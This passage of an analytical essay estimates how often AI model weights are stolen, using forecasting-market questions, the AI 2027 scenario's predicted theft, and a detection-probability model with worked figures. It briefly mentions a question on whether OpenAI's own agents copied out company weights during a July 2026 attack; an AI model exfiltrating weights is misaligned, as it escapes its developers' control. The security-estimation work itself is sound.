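The resale estimate has no equivalent for weights stolen by a state agency, because the agency needs no dealers and has nothing to advertise. The 25 per cent detection rate for chips is also a poor guide. Epoch AI argues that catching one repeat smuggler can reveal many earlier shipments. Chips move in thousands, through brokers who keep records and need customers, while a thief needs only one complete copy of a model. Quiet thefts of weights by state agencies are therefore probably detected at a lower rate than chip smuggling, though no public evidence shows how much lower.

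### Forecasting questions and what they resolve on

Forecasting sites provide another kind of estimate: their users assign probabilities to thefts that are not yet publicly known. However, most of the questions are about whether a theft is publicly reported, and the meaning of a probability depends on the question's exact rules.

One of the more active markets is Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, on which people bet with play money. It resolves yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack after the question opened and "believes that the weights of at least one of its proprietary models were stolen". On 9 May 2026 the market's probability was 41 per cent.

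These rules would exclude a theft from xAI, as well as a theft that the FBI announced but the developer said nothing about. They might also exclude a theft by an engineer who walked out with the files on a drive, depending on whether the person resolving the question considered that a cyberattack.

One automated trading account estimated the chance at 18 per cent and cited an incident in April 2026 in which someone gained unauthorised access to a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had stolen the weights, so the incident would not have resolved the question. Another automated account put the chance at about 25 per cent in a comment and listed three hurdles: an attacker has to succeed, the attacker has to take weights rather than something else, and the company has to announce it.

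The market's 41 per cent looks high judging only by the record of documented thefts. According to one of the comments, the market had run for two and a half years without one. If a forecaster starts by treating every rate of reported thefts as equally plausible, then after T years without one, the chance of one in the next t years is t/(T + t). With T at 2.5 years and about 0.65 years left, that is 21 per cent. Traders might have had good reason to expect more thefts than before, but a bet of only 78 units of play money was enough to move the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent.

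Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...* has more elaborate rules. The developer must have more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A partly trained model counts if training was at least 70 per cent complete. A government, the victim or another authoritative source must specifically name Russian actors, and attributing the theft to "state-sponsored actors" would not be enough.

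Both the theft and the attribution must happen before 2030. If attribution took fifteen months, the time it took the public to learn of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, a theft after September 2028 would come too late to count. In December 2025 the market stood at 50 per cent, but that figure is close to worthless because the market had only three traders.

Other questions cover only public leaks. Metaculus, a site that scores its users' forecasts, asked *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) about OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta shared with researchers on request. The 57 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent, and the question resolved as no. It would still have resolved as no if a researcher had privately given a copy to a foreign laboratory.

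Manifold's question *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, about a model that predicts protein structures, has a similar limit. It counts only weights "leaked to the public through unauthorized channels".

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* asked whether OpenAI's own agents had copied out any of the company's weights. In September, fourteen forecasters put the probability of confirmation at 7 per cent. Because the question requires confirmation, it would presumably resolve as no if OpenAI could not tell from its logs whether any weights had been copied.

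A broader Metaculus question, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...*, comes closer to measuring theft itself. It asks whether anyone will steal or leak such weights before 2030. It had only seven forecasters by October 2025. It also covers any system from a frontier laboratory, so the leak of a small, outdated model might be enough for it to resolve as yes. Even this question can resolve as yes after a theft only if somebody finds out about it.

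In *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated...*, Metaculus accounts for the possibility that a stolen model is outdated by asking whether the computing used to train it exceeded thresholds that rise between 2026 and 2040. Unlike a count of thefts, a series of answers would show whether thieves were keeping up with the frontier.

Even past leaks can be hard to count. In 2024 RAND counted one definite leak of a leading model and a second that was debatable. A forecaster who used this count as a base rate could double the estimate by including the debatable case.

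### The theft in the AI 2027 scenario

The best-known prediction of a specific theft comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes China stealing the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model, Agent-2, in early 2027.

Dean chose the date partly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at each leading American company could work with the weights, which made insiders hard to guard against. He also expected companies to begin restricting high-bandwidth connections out of their data centres in 2026, but thought they would need about another year, and government help, to withstand the most capable states. His date for the theft falls between those two stages.

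Dean expects the American government to find out about the theft within a month, which implies a high detection probability and a short delay, but only for the government. He does not say when the public would learn of it, and officials might well prefer to keep it secret while they decide how to respond.

A lack of public reports in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the prediction. Suppose someone thinks the theft has a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by the end of the year. After a year without reports, their estimate that it happened should fall only to 41 per cent.

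Dean also cites anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, which he says showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that companies' security was far too weak to prevent such a theft. The polls were about theft and the Manifold markets are about public reports, so a high figure in the polls and a low one in the markets can both be right.

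They are not fully independent either. One automated account on Manifold cited Dean's date as a reason to bet against a disclosure in 2026. If many traders did the same, the market price would partly reflect his judgement and be a weaker check on it.

### From a reported theft to any theft

The recording model can convert a forecast of reported thefts into a forecast of all thefts. If there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one theft will happen and become public during a period, the chance of no reported theft is 0.9, so the expected number of reported thefts is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

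If p = 0.25, the expected number of all thefts is four times the expected number of reported thefts, or 0.42. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − e^(−0.42), or about 34 per cent. In general, if q is the chance of at least one reported theft, the chance of at least one theft, reported or not, is 1 − (1 − q)^(1/p).

Dividing 10 per cent by 0.25 gives 40 per cent, which would be correct if at most one theft could occur. The Poisson result is lower because it allows for several thefts, and the chance that at least one is exposed rises with their number.

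| Chance of a reported theft | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 34% | 19% | 12% |
| 18% (one automated trader) | 86% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| 41% (Manifold, May 2026) | 99% | 88% | 65% | 48% |

The bottom row helps test the market price of 41 per cent. Anyone who accepts that price and believes that only a quarter of thefts become public in time has to accept an 88 per cent chance that somebody will steal weights from one of four companies within eight months. A person who finds 88 per cent implausible would have to lower the 41 per cent or raise p.

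For this conversion, p has to match the question. On the first Manifold market, p is the chance that one of the four companies will disclose a theft before 2027. A newspaper report would make the public more likely to learn of a theft, but it wouldn't necessarily raise p. The deadline lowers p further, since a company would have only weeks to disclose a theft that happened in December 2026.

Forecasting sites have good reason to ask about reported thefts rather than all thefts, because only forecasts of reported thefts can be scored when the deadline passes. Secret thefts remain unknown, so a forecaster who is badly wrong about them may never find out. A government deciding how well to protect a model needs an estimate of all thefts, and has to supply its own p to get it.

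### Who could supply a detection probability

A defensible p would probably combine separate estimates, because a theft becomes public only after several steps. Suppose that a developer notices 60 per cent of thefts and establishes in 80 per cent of those cases that the thief took weights, and that half of these confirmed cases become public within a year. Then p is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. Different people have the knowledge to estimate each factor.

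Developers could measure the first by hiring an outside team to copy a dummy file as large as a real model and seeing whether the security staff notice. A precise estimate would require many attempts. If the staff noticed six out of ten, the 95 per cent range for the true rate would run from about 26 to 88 per cent. A hired team also has less money and patience than a foreign intelligence service, so the test would overstate how often the staff would notice the thieves who matter most.

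Congress or a regulator could estimate how often thefts that companies have confirmed become public. If the companies that Khanna wrote to reported eight confirmed thefts of any kind to his committee, and the public already knew of two, the disclosure rate would be one in four. The EU's AI Office could make the same comparison with the incident reports it receives. Either could publish the rate without naming a company, although with very few cases even the rate might identify one.

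Intelligence agencies may be the only ones able to estimate how many thefts developers miss. An agency that monitors foreign governments might find stolen models in their possession, and could use capture-recapture to estimate the number of missed thefts from the overlap between its list and the developers' lists. The lists would have to be independent, though. If the agency warns a developer each time it finds a stolen model, the overlap will grow and the estimate will be too low.

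Outsiders can still borrow a rate from another crime, as Epoch AI did, or ask experts. A borrowed rate is more credible if it was measured with something like random checks. A tax authority, for example, can audit a random sample of returns and find evasion that ordinary enforcement would have missed. No one performs random forensic audits of AI developers, so there is no equivalent figure for weights. Experts can account for how weight theft differs from fraud, but they mostly know about the thefts that somebody noticed.

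An outsider without a good estimate of p should repeat the calculation for each plausible value and average the results, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose 0.1 and 0.5 seem equally likely. A 10 per cent chance of a reported theft then implies a 65 per cent chance of any theft if p is 0.1 and a 19 per cent chance if p is 0.5, which averages 42 per cent. Using the average p of 0.3 would give only 30 per cent, because it underweights the possibility that most thefts stay hidden.
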